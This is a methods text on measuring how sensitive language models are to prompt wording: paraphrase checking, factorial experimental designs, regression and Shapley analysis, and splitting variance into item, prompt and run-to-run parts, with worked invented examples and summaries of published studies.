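A paraphrase can also make a question clearer without changing its answer. Romanou and colleagues suggest this as one reason why GPT-4o's paraphrases did comparatively little harm to accuracy, since the rewriting may have standardised the language or produced the kind of text that models handle best. In an extreme example from Thakur and colleagues, the original question asks what John spends on 4 apples at $3 and 2 oranges at $5. The rewording names each quantity and supplies the formula, which multiplies price by quantity for each fruit and adds the results. The answer is $22 both times,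 so any check based on the answer will pass the rewording, even though the reader no longer has to work out what to multiply. Qwen3-8B nevertheless got the reworded version wrong, so a person's sense of which wording is easier may not hold for a model. Asking annotators about difficulty as well as meaning would at least flag such cases.

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited 400 model-written paraphrases and found that changes in meaning were rare, but six paraphrases stopped mid-sentence and eight questions had rewordings identical to each other. Identical rewordings make a model look more stable than it is, because it is answering the same text again.

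### Combining checks

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put several checks in sequence:

1. Discard a paraphrase if it shares 80% or more of its words with the original.
2. Ask GPT-4.1-mini whether the two questions have the same meaning and assumptions, with YES or NO as the only permitted replies.
3. Use a second, smaller model to test whether each question implies the other.
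4. Have people judge a sample, here about 1,250 pairs.

The human judgements matched the automatic ones on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the test set. The first step removes near-copies, but it would also remove deliberate one-word changes such as "excludes" to "lacks", so it doesn't suit every experiment.

Faghih and colleagues then also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase of the GSM8K problems, which raised agreement with the human judgements from 92.4% to about 97.7%. They report that their conclusions stayed the same. The broad pattern did, but the results for strong models changed considerably. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share of questions on which the original wording gave a different result from the majority of wordings fell from 2.66% to 1.35%. For Llama-3 8B, it fell only from 13.68% to 13.10%. When a model makes few errors, a small number of faulty paraphrases can account for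 much of its apparent sensitivity, so tests of strong models need the strictest checking.

If annotators judge paraphrases before anyone runs the models, the results cannot influence which ones they reject. Annotators for *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) judged 328 paraphrases this way and found that 319 kept the task unchanged. The researchers left the nine doubtful ones in the test set, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues removed theirs. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter makes it in advance, and reporting scores with and without the doubtful paraphrases shows whether the choice affected the results.

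### What to record

Other researchers can't repeat a perturbation from its name alone. By default, Brittlebench's "typos" setting gives each word a 50% chance of alteration and uses a 50% rate for characters, while qstn's typo functions use a 10% chance per character. Two papers could therefore both report the effect of typos after altering the text by very different amounts.

Random edits also need a seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random choices. In perturber, the rule-based edits give the same output whenever the text, settings and seed are the same. The typo functions in qstn take no seed, so the user has to set one for Python's random number generator beforehand and record it.

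A seed may not reproduce a paraphrase written by a language model. Tran excludes the 16 model-written perturbations from the tool's guarantee of identical output, and a company may change or withdraw the model that writes them. The record should include the paraphrasing model, its version and settings, and the exact request sent to it, but the only dependable way to repeat the test is to save the paraphrases themselves.

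Order matters when a variant has more than one edit. Tran's example starts with "hello world". Capitalising each word and then merging the two gives "HelloWorld", whereas merging first leaves only one word to capitalise and gives "Helloworld". A usable record for one variant might look like this:

```
Item: 17
Component changed: instance content
Edits, in order: title_case, then word_merge
Settings: tool defaults, version noted
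Seed: 0
Text before: hello world
Text after: HelloWorld
Correct answer: unchanged
Meaning check: accepted by both annotators
```

PromptSuite can export much of this automatically, including each full prompt, its template and any update to the correct answer. The full prompt is worth keeping even when the edit changed only one component, because it shows any stray space or missing line break elsewhere, which would be a second, unintended perturbation. Rejected variants also belong in the record, with the reason for each rejection, so that other researchers can apply a stricter or looser standard to the same set.

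## Changing one component at a time or several together

Once an experimenter has several checked versions of each component, they have to decide which combinations to run. This decision affects the number of model calls and determines whether the experiment can detect two changes that are harmless alone but harmful together.

### Three designs and their cost

Suppose each of the four components has five versions, the original and four alternatives. A one-at-a-time design needs the original prompt and four variants for each component, or 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 prompts. A full factorial design includes every combination, or 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts. The experimenter can also draw a random sample of these combinations, such as 60.

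| Design | Prompts | Calls on 50 items | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 17 | 850 | The effect of each change on the original prompt |
| Random sample | 60 | 3,000 | The average effect of each version across many prompts |
| Full factorial | 625 | 31,250 | Both of these, and how every pair or larger group of changes combines |

In the random sample, each version of the instruction appears in about 12 prompts, which is enough for a rough average. Each pairing of an instruction with a format appears in only two or three prompts, which is too few to learn much about that pair.

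The full factorial requires so many calls mainly because of the number of versions. With two versions of each component, there are only 16 combinations, or 800 calls on 50 items. An experimenter who suspects that components affect each other can therefore check with a manageable number of calls by testing fewer wordings.

### Main effects and interactions

Here are invented accuracies for two versions of the instruction and two of the format:

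| | Original format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 70% | 69% |
| New instruction | 68% | 50% |

The new instruction alone costs 2 points and the new format alone costs 1. If the effects simply added up, the prompt with both changes would score 67%. It scores 50%, so the interaction is

50 − 68 − 69 + 70 = −17 points

A new instruction might tell the model to write its reply after the label "Answer:", while a new format renames that label. Each change could have little effect alone, but the two conflict when combined. A one-at-a-time experiment would never run the prompt with both changes, so a researcher would conclude that neither component matters much.

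The main effect of a change is its average effect over the versions of the other components. The new instruction lowers the score by 2 points with the original format and 19 with the new one, so its main effect is −10.5. The main effect of the new format is the average of −1 and −18, or −9.5. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace these definitions to the statistician Frank Yates in the 1930s. Yates also halved the interaction, which would make it −8.5 here, so the convention a paper uses is worth checking.

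Both −2 and −10.5 are correct measures of the new instruction's effect. Someone who will keep the original format needs the −2, while the −10.5 is more useful to someone who wants to describe the effect in a way that doesn't depend on one format.

Factorial designs also use calls efficiently. With 1,200 calls, a one-at-a-time design gives 400 to each of three prompts, so it estimates the instruction's effect by comparing 400 calls with 400. A factorial design gives 300 calls to each of four prompts, two of which have the new instruction, so it compares 600 calls with 600. The same 1,200 calls can also be used to estimate the format's effect. Walwyn and colleagues describe a heart attack trial, ISIS-2, that gained the same efficiency by testing aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase on the same 17,187 patients, on the assumption that the two drugs did not interact.

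Interactions are harder to measure precisely than main effects. With independent calls, the standard error of the −17 interaction would be twice that of a main effect, because the interaction depends on the differences among four groups of 300. Measuring it as precisely as a main effect would take four times as many calls.

### Running only some of the combinations

A fractional factorial is a deliberately chosen subset of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of five choices in training small models, ran a balanced set of 16 of the 32 possible combinations. This design needs fewer runs but causes aliasing, which means that certain effects cannot be distinguished from each other.

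For example, suppose an instruction, a format and a set of demonstrations each have two versions, and a researcher tests four of the eight combinations. Three prompts change one component each, and the fourth changes all three. The new instruction appears in the prompt that changes only the instruction and in the prompt that changes everything. These are also the only two prompts in which the format and the demonstrations are both original or both new. If these two prompts score worse than the other two, the cause could be the new instruction or an interaction between the format and the demonstrations.

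Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, adapt the idea to long lists of optional components. They consider 15 short additions to a prompt, such as a role or a request to check the answer, and include exactly three in each prompt because models perform less well when given many directives at once. They run 21 of the 455 possible prompts, selected so that the components appear about equally often, as do pairs of components. Each component appears in 4.2 prompts on average. But 21 prompts with three pairs each can include at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, so at least 42 pairs never occur. The design can help find the few components that matter, provided their effects are close to additive.

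Experimenters can save more by giving each prompt only some of the items. PromptEval, a method that Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), estimates how accuracy varies over a large set of templates in this way:

1. Choose template–item pairs at random, while keeping the number of items per template and the number of templates per item roughly equal.
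2. Run those pairs and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit a model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on how favourable the template is and how difficult the item is.
4. Estimate each template's accuracy from its actual results on the items it received and its predicted results on the rest.

In its simplest form, the model in step 3 is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the favourability of template i and βⱼ is the difficulty of item j. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%, and when θᵢ is higher by 1, it is 73%. A template that happened to receive hard items is not penalised, because the results from other templates show that those items are hard.

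On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with as many model calls as it takes to test two templates in full. Within single tasks, 200 calls were usually enough to estimate the median template's score, but estimating the best and worst templates' scores took more.

The basic version gives each template one number, without showing which component produced it. Maia Polo and colleagues also tried a version that describes each template by features such as its line breaks and colons, which is close to a regression on components. That version did poorly on LMentry, a set of simple language tasks. Neither version has a term for a template that suits some items better than others.

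Researchers are still looking for ways to learn more from a small number of calls. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which cites PromptEval, proposes a different statistical model for low-budget evaluations. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) compares several designs for a prompt experiment on a DeepSeek model, all with the same response budget. It varies prompt length, persona and two features of the role, and tests the evidence after every batch instead of only at the end. Researchers can also use a pilot study to decide how to divide calls among prompts, items and repeats.

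### Regression and Shapley values

With many combinations, experimenters usually summarise the scores with a regression. Let xᵢ be 1 if component i is present in a prompt and 0 if it is absent. An additive, or first-order, regression assumes that

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + error

The intercept b₀ is the predicted score with no optional components, and bᵢ is the predicted change from adding component i. To allow two components to interact, the experimenter adds a term such as b₁₂x₁x₂, which applies only when both are present. If the variables instead mark whether a component has been reworded, the coefficients describe sensitivity to wording rather than the component's contribution.

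For the invented table, a regression with an interaction term fits perfectly, with an intercept of 70 and coefficients of −2, −1 and −17. The best-fitting additive regression has an intercept of 74.25 and coefficients of −10.5 and −9.5. Its prediction for every cell is wrong by 4.25 points. For the baseline, it predicts 74.25% when the actual score is 70%. Yet its R², the share of variation in the scores that it accounts for, is 0.74. R² can therefore be fairly high even when the interaction is large, and an intercept that doesn't match the measured baseline is a warning sign.

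Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a prompt, imagine adding the components one by one in every possible order. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it joins:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other components, |S| is the number of components in S, and v is the score. In the invented example, the new instruction changes the score by −2 if it comes first and by −19 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −10.5. The format's value is −9.5. The two values add up to the full drop of 20 points because Shapley values always sum to the total change in score.

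With two components, Shapley values equal main effects. With three, a main effect gives equal weight to the four possible states of the other two components. A Shapley value gives a third of the weight to the state in which both are absent, a third to the state in which both are present, and a sixth to each of the two states in which only one is present.

Shapley values divide an interaction among the components involved, so the −17 is included in the −10.5 and −9.5 and does not appear separately. To see it, the experimenter has to calculate pairwise Shapley interactions, which give each pair its own number. Exact values also require testing every combination, or 32 prompts for five components and 32,768 for fifteen. A model's answers can also vary randomly. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that storing and reusing one answer per combination preserves the mathematical properties but makes the model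 look more consistent than it is.

### One sum and 8,192 prompts

*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) tested every combination of a set of prompt components on a single item, "3+2=". A prompt could begin with one of three helpful instructions, one of three unhelpful instructions, a lone underscore, or none of these. Ten solved sums, five true and five false, could each be present or absent, and every prompt ended with the query. The eight possible openings and ten optional sums give 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts.

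The score was the probability that the model's next token was "5", divided by the same probability when the prompt contained only the query. That baseline probability was 0.38 for Mistral-7B, a base model, and 0.22 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. An additive regression had an adjusted R², which accounts for the number of terms, of 0.72 for Mistral and 0.76 for GPT-OSS.

| Component | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
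|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1.604 | 3.324 |
| "Pretend you're a math expert" | +0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next" | +0.069 | −2.929 |
| "To do addition, add the two numbers" | +0.176 | +0.130 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers" | +0.134 | +0.069 |
| The five true sums | −0.033 to +0.228 | +0.127 to +0.538 |
| The five false sums | −0.586 to −0.093 | −0.745 to −0.085 |

All five false sums lowered the score for both models. True sums mostly raised it, though "0+1=1" slightly lowered it for Mistral. The effects of the instructions showed no such pattern. Telling the models to subtract when adding raised the score a little, while the expert persona left Mistral's score almost unchanged and lowered GPT-OSS's by a very large amount. The score depends only on the next token, so GPT-OSS's may have dropped because the model was about to write some words before the answer.

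The additive model mispredicts the score for the query alone, which is 1.0 by definition because it is a probability divided by itself. The regressions' intercepts are 1.604 and 3.324. The second, for GPT-OSS, implies a probability of about 0.73 for a prompt whose measured probability was 0.22. The additive model also predicts impossible scores. For GPT-OSS with the expert persona and all five false sums, the coefficients add up to −1.29, but a ratio of probabilities can't be negative.

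R² can be high despite this error because the bare query is only one of 8,192 prompts, and only eight prompts contain no solved sums. The error may arise because the first sum, true or false, shows the model that a number should come next, and later sums add little of that benefit. Comparing the bare query with the prompts that contain exactly one sum would test this.

The error affects the paper's conclusion that the components hindered both models more than they helped. Lauziere and colleagues infer this from the negative sum of all the coefficients. But the average score over all prompts was 1.05 for Mistral and 2.36 for GPT-OSS, so the typical prompt did slightly better than the bare query for one model and much better for the other. The coefficients are mostly negative, but they are measured from an intercept that is far too high. The sum also combines instructions that could never appear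 in the same prompt.

Lauziere and colleagues checked their regressions by calculating Shapley values, which correlated with the coefficients at 0.969 and 0.997. This agreement is weak support for additivity because both methods average over the same combinations. In the invented 2 by 2 table, they agree exactly despite the 17-point interaction.

Regressions that included interactions among the solved sums fit better, with an adjusted R² of 0.846 for Mistral and 0.802 for GPT-OSS. Among the interactions that Lauziere and colleagues selected by statistical significance, most pairs of false sums had a positive coefficient (11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS). A second false sum therefore usually did less damage than it would have alone. None of these regressions includes an interaction between an instruction and a solved sum, so we can't tell whether the persona's large effect on GPT-OSS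 depended on the demonstrations, even though Lauziere and colleagues ran all the prompts needed to test this. The study also used only one item, so the coefficients may not hold for any other sum.

### Format, persona and urgency in code generation

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran a full factorial experiment on 164 programming problems, varying the output format, the system message and the urgency of the request. The required output was plain code, JSON or XML. The system message was empty, described a generic developer or described an expert. The request contained no urgency, a moderate appeal for care or an emergency with jobs at stake. Five OpenAI models answered every problem once with each of the 27 combinations.

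For each of the eight prompts that combined a format, a persona and some urgency, Jadhav and colleagues calculated the gap between the actual score and the sum of the separate effects:

gap = actual score − (bare score + effect of format + effect of persona + effect of urgency)

The largest gap was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency together. Going by the published percentages, the model solved 121 problems with the bare prompt, 130 with JSON alone, 117 with the persona alone and 135 with the urgency alone. Adding the separate effects gives 121 + 9 − 4 + 14 = 140. With all three together, the model solved 120, which is 20 problems or 12.2 percentage points fewer.

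Jadhav and colleagues call the gap a three-way interaction, but it also includes the interactions within each pair of changes. The three-way interaction is what remains after subtracting these pairwise interactions. The researchers ran the prompts needed to separate the two kinds but report only the combined figure.

The paper calls these gaps degradation, meaning that a prompt scored below the sum of its components' separate effects, but this can be misread as a drop from the bare prompt. The prompt with the 12.2-point gap solved only one problem fewer than the bare prompt. With XML, the expert persona and extreme urgency, GPT-4o-mini reached 84.8%, its highest score on any of the 27 prompts, yet this counts as degradation because the separate effects predicted 87.8%. Part of the shortfall could be overlap, since a problem that either JSON or urgency alone would fix counts twice in the prediction.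 Overlap can't explain all of it, because the prompt with JSON, persona and urgency solved 120 problems, well below the 135 solved with urgency alone, so some of the additions must have done harm in combination.

The averages over all 27 prompts are better evidence of an interaction. Asking GPT-4o-mini for JSON raised its score from 73.8% to 79.3% when nothing else changed. But the nine prompts that asked for JSON averaged 75.4%, compared with 78.1% for the nine that asked for plain code. An experiment that changed one component at a time would have shown that JSON helped in the bare prompt but missed that it hurt on average.

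The average gap was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1. Adding up the separate effects would therefore have worked reasonably well for the GPT-4.1 models. The paper's significance tests compare chosen pairs of prompts and don't test the gaps. Each model's eight gaps are also not independent, because they all use the same bare score. If that score were one point too low, every gap would be two points too low.

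Results for the reasoning model o3-mini show how much a component's measured effect can depend on the baseline. The model scored 59.8% with the bare prompt and between 77% and 92% with every other one. From a one-at-a-time experiment, we would conclude that format, persona and urgency each add roughly 20 to 30 points, but almost any addition was enough to produce a gain of that size. Jadhav and colleagues sensibly left this model out of the gap analysis.

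### Two experiments with five optional parts

In *Adaptive Prompting*, Spliethöver, Knebler and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that ask whether a text is socially biased. Every prompt contained the task description and the text, and could also include a persona, a definition of bias, demonstrations, a hint listing possible types of bias, and reasoning steps. They chose demonstrations in three ways, which brought the number of prompts to 64, and ran the prompts with three models on three data sets. This took 26 hours for the smallest model and 140 for the largest, on a cluster of 20 high-end processors.

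In one result for the model Command-R, on a data set of stereotypes, whether the hint helped or hurt depended on the rest of the prompt. Adding it to the basic prompt raised macro F1, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.462 to 0.584. Adding the same hint to a prompt with a persona, a definition and demonstrations lowered the score from 0.671 to 0.582.

Spliethöver and colleagues then tested whether knowing about interactions helps in choosing a prompt. They calculated Shapley values on one portion of the data, picked the combination with the highest predicted score, and measured it on another portion. They then repeated this with pairwise interactions included. Including interactions reliably helped only on the stereotype data, where it gave a better prompt in six of nine cases and an equally good one in the other three. Across the two other data sets, the resulting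 prompt was better in five cases, worse in six and equally good in seven.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) found a case where an additive model predicted better than one with pairwise interactions. Liu tested all 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection prompts for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. On 100 questions that require information from several documents, an additive regression had an R² of 0.916, and adding the ten pairwise interactions raised it only to 0.937. Liu also predicted each combination's score from a regression fitted to the other 31. The additive regression scored 0.872 on this test. The pairwise regression scored only 0.748 because it has 16 coefficients, which are too many to estimate well from 32 scores.

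A high R² doesn't show that the components barely interact. The tool-use prompt has by far the largest effect. Combinations that include it score 0.204 on average, compared with 0.043 for those that don't. It contains the command for submitting an answer, so leaving it out is a severe handicap. A regression can get a high R² by capturing that one difference, even if it misses interactions among the other components.

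Liu reports several such interactions, but they come from a single run. In that run, adding structured reasoning to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. When Liu repeated the larger combination ten times, it averaged 0.170, so most of the apparent gain may have been luck.

### Choosing a design

A one-at-a-time design is reasonable when the original prompt will stay in use and the experimenter wants to know how much small changes to it would affect the score. It also takes little compute to screen many versions this way before a larger experiment. With little extra work, the experimenter can add a few prompts that combine changes and compare each one's change in score with the sum of the separate effects. Brittlebench likewise includes some paired perturbations. In the invented table, one extra prompt would be enough to measure the whole 17-point interaction.

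A full factorial is worth running when a few components have two or three versions each and the conclusion depends on how they combine. For example, a company choosing an output format for prompts that already contain a persona and an urgent request needs to test the formats in combination with both. Model calls should go to repeats or more items before additional versions, since estimating interactions takes more data than estimating main effects.

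When no original prompt serves as the baseline, a random sample of combinations better represents a model's typical score, and each component's average effect then applies to a wide range of prompts. If there are a dozen or more optional components and probably only a few matter, a fractional design like that of Xie and colleagues can find candidates with far fewer prompts. A full factorial on those candidates can then show whether their effects persist in combination.

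## Separating the effect of a prompt change from item difficulty and chance

Every design produces a grid of raw data with a row for each item, a column for each variant, and a right or wrong answer in each cell. Results vary because some items are harder than others, the prompt changes, and a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. To measure sensitivity to a component, an experimenter has to separate the effect of the prompt change from item difficulty and chance.

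### Shifts, spreads and flips

Suppose a model scores 70% with the original prompt. Five variants with typos score between 64% and 66%, so they lower average accuracy by about 5 points but barely differ from one another. Five paraphrases of the instruction still average 70%, but their scores range from 60% to 80%. A new separator leaves the score at exactly 70%, but 10% of the items change from wrong to right and another 10% from right to wrong. Neither the average nor the spread shows that 20% of the results changed.

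Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found real flips of this kind. They asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 100 times after "Please answer the following question" and 100 times after "I order you to answer the following question". The two wordings did not differ significantly over the whole test, but the success rate on one question was 61 percentage points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other. Differences that large are far beyond what chance would produce with 100 runs per wording, even after allowing for 198 comparisons.

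*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptSensiScore, a measure that counts flips. For each item, it takes every pair of variants and calculates the share of pairs in which one variant gets the item right and the other gets it wrong. The score is the average of these shares over all items. If the model answers an item correctly with three of four variants, three of the six pairs disagree, so the item's share is 0.5. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a score below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness.

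Other measures use the model's answers directly. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) defines *sensitivity* for classification tasks as how much a model's predictions vary when the prompt is rephrased. Sensitivity can be computed without an answer key, and it includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The same paper defines *consistency*, which is high when rephrasings have similar effects on all items of the same class. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes POSIX, an index that uses the probabilities of the model's responses, so it can detect a loss of confidence before any answer changes.

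| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the mean | Average accuracy before and after the change | Gains and losses that cancel out |
| Range or standard deviation | The accuracies of the variants | Flips that leave accuracy the same |
| PromptSensiScore | Right or wrong, item by item | A change from one wrong answer to another |
| Sensitivity of predictions | The answers, without a key | Whether the changes help or harm |
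| POSIX | Probabilities of responses | Any model whose probabilities are unavailable |

### Answers that change when the prompt does not

Many of these experiments set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to 0. The model should then always pick the most likely token and give the same output whenever it gets the same prompt. In practice, the output may still vary, partly because servers process requests in batches, which can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations.

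*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, incidentally shows how much results can vary when the prompt stays the same. Two of its configurations differ only in what happens after a failed first attempt, so their first attempts should have matched. But even at temperature 0, the first attempt at 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. That is a PromptSensiScore of 0.115, which would just miss Zhuo and colleagues' threshold for high robustness. The rate is probably lower on a multiple-choice test, because small differences can compound more over a long coding task than in a one-letter answer.

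Chance can also produce a small difference in mean scores. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared a system prompt describing a profession with a baseline prompt three times on the same 280 questions. The profession prompt's advantage was 1.8 points (five questions) in the first run, 0.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. A researcher who had stopped after the first run might have reported a gain of 1.8 points.

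Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, names two sources of error in a score. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from testing on one of many equally good samples of questions. Repeating the run reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

Repeated runs are most informative when analysed item by item. In a simulation by Wang, a model answered 100 questions five times, with a 50% chance of success each time. An experimenter can estimate the prediction noise from the variance of the five overall scores, or by calculating the variance of the five results for each question, averaging over the questions, and dividing by 100. Both estimates are right on average, but the first had about 500 times the variance of the second. The three differences in *Scientific Agents* are therefore only a rough guide to how much that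 comparison varies.

Variants should also answer the same items, because a hard item then counts against both of them. If A and B are the results of two variants on an item, then

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when both variants tend to succeed on the same items, which makes the estimated difference more precise. Wang shows this with two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, the models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

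With one run of each variant, a paired comparison is easy to do by hand. Let a be the number of items that only variant A gets right, and b the number that only variant B gets right. Then

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

and a value above about 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose that on 200 items, a is 18 and b is 10. Variant A scores 4 points higher, but z is 8 / √28, or 1.5, so the difference could easily be chance. The 172 items on which the variants agree don't affect the calculation.

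### Splitting the variance of right and wrong answers

Romanou and colleagues used a similar split to separate item difficulty from sensitivity to the prompt in Brittlebench. Score each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. Let pᵢ be the share of variants with which the model gets item i right, and let p̄ be the average of these shares over all items, which is also the overall accuracy. The variance of a set of ones and zeros is the share of ones multiplied by the share of zeros, so

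total variance = p̄(1 − p̄)

item part = average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

prompt part = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The item part, the average of pᵢ² minus p̄², measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model. The prompt part, p̄ minus the average of pᵢ², measures how much the results for a single item vary between variants. Adding them cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves the total, p̄ − p̄², which is p̄(1 − p̄).

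Here is the calculation for four invented items:

| Item | Variants answered correctly (pᵢ) | (pᵢ − p̄)² | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.191 | 0 |
| B | 75% | 0.035 | 0.188 |
| C | 50% | 0.004 | 0.250 |
| D | 0% | 0.316 | 0 |
| Average | 56.25% | 0.137 | 0.109 |

The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or 0.246. The item part is 0.137 and the prompt part is 0.109, so the prompt share is 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%. Items A and D add nothing to the prompt part, because no variant changes their results.

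The prompt part contains the same information as PromptSensiScore. For right-or-wrong results with V variants, PromptSensiScore equals the prompt part multiplied by 2V / (V − 1). With four variants, PromptSensiScore would be 0.29 here.

Neither number shows whether some variants are better overall. Suppose there are four variants, and item B fails only with the fourth. If item C fails with the second and third, the variants score 75%, 50%, 50% and 50%. If item C instead fails with the third and fourth, they score 75%, 75%, 50% and 25%. The prompt share is 44% in both cases, but the range is 25 points in the first and 50 in the second. A high prompt share can therefore come from a few bad variants or from scattered flips that mostly cancel out.

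### What the Brittlebench shares mean

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Romanou and colleagues report that prompt changes account for roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models they tested, all from the Llama and Qwen families. The share was lower for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but still over 25%. Larger open-weight models did not have clearly lower shares than smaller ones. To calculate each model's share, they add up the variance due to prompt changes across all the test sets and divide it by the model's summed total variance.

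These are shares of each model's own variance, so they don't measure how often its answers flip. If a model gets 96 of 100 items right with every variant and the other four right with half the variants, its accuracy is 98%, its total variance is 0.0196 and its prompt part is 0.01, so its prompt share is 51%. That is higher than the 44% for the four invented items, although the prompt part is less than a tenth as large. Any report of the share should therefore also give the absolute size of the prompt part.

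A high prompt share can also mean that the model is guessing. If it guesses at random on four-option questions, it answers each item correctly with about a quarter of the prompt variants. All items then appear equally difficult, so the item share is close to zero and nearly all the variance counts as prompt sensitivity. The prompt share was above half for MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty dominated for ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA and now differ mainly in robustness. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is hard enough that guessing seems at least as likely an explanation for the weaker models.

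The shares are also upper bounds on the effect of prompt changes, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, because they ran each variant of each item only once. With several runs per cell, the variance would split into three parts:

total variance = item part + prompt part + run part

With only one run, the prompt part includes the run part. Suppose that 10% of answers flip between two identical runs. Two runs of an item with success rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the run part, p(1 − p), is half the flip rate, or 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 from the prompt part of 0.109 would lower the prompt share for the four invented items from 44% to 24%.

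Finally, the shares depend on which changes the experimenter makes. Brittlebench's default typos are heavy, and its perturbations lower most models' accuracy by several points. Romanou and colleagues point out that more aggressive changes would automatically increase the part due to the prompt. Their scores can rank models tested on the same perturbations, but a 50% share isn't a fixed property of a model.

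### Projecting the error of a planned test

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, is concerned with the final average score, and with how far it would move if someone repeated the test with other items and other prompts. The method starts from a mixed model, which is a regression that treats some causes of variation as random draws and others as fixed choices:

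result = overall average + item + prompt + temperature + model + pairwise interactions + leftover variation + run-to-run noise

Items and prompts are random effects, because the experimenter wants conclusions that hold for items and prompts outside the test. The model and the temperature are fixed effects, because people usually choose them deliberately. Fitting this regression to data from a crossed experiment gives a variance for each random effect.

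The next step is to project the error of a test that nobody has run yet. For one model at one temperature, with N items, V prompts and R runs of each combination, the main terms are

variance of the average score = item variance / N + prompt variance / V + item–prompt variance / (N × V) + run variance / (N × V × R)

Prompt variance here means differences between prompts in average accuracy. Item–prompt variance is an interaction that covers flips between right and wrong answers on particular items. Brittlebench's prompt part includes both, whereas in Messing's formula they shrink at different rates. Adding items averages out these flips, but only adding prompts reduces the error from one prompt's overall advantage.

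The table below applies the formula to invented variances of 0.16 for items, 0.0004 for prompts, 0.04 for item–prompt combinations and 0.02 for runs. Each design uses 800 calls.

| Items | Prompts | Runs | Projected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 points |
| 400 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 points |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | 4 | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 8 | 1 | 4.2 points |

Repeating each call four times is a poor use of the budget here, because averaging over 200 items already made run-to-run noise small. With a single prompt, the error can't fall below 2 points (the square root of 0.0004) however many items there are. Ordinary confidence intervals don't include this minimum error, so they become too narrow as the test grows. In Messing's simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, 95% confidence intervals from a single judging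 model and prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches.

In practice nobody knows the variances in advance, so Messing recommends a pilot:

1. Run a small crossed experiment on the factors that will vary in real use.
2. Fit the mixed model to estimate the variance of each term.
3. Put the estimates into the formula for each design that the budget allows.
4. Run the design with the lowest projected error.

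Messing tried this on a pool of 200 MMLU questions, with 30 as the pilot. The pilot-based plan used its calls first on the other 170 questions, then on additional prompts. A plan that asked every question three times with one prompt had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error, depending on the budget. A plan that asked each question once with one prompt did better, but it stopped improving when the questions ran out, and at large budgets its error was about twice that of the pilot-based plan. Much of that advantage depends on the small pool. With thousands of questions, adding more would have stayed worthwhile for longer.

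### Why the published shares disagree

In Messing's full MMLU experiment, accuracy with the four prompts ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Terms involving prompts made up only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and differences between questions made up about 80%. For the same test set, Romanou and colleagues put the prompt share at more than half.

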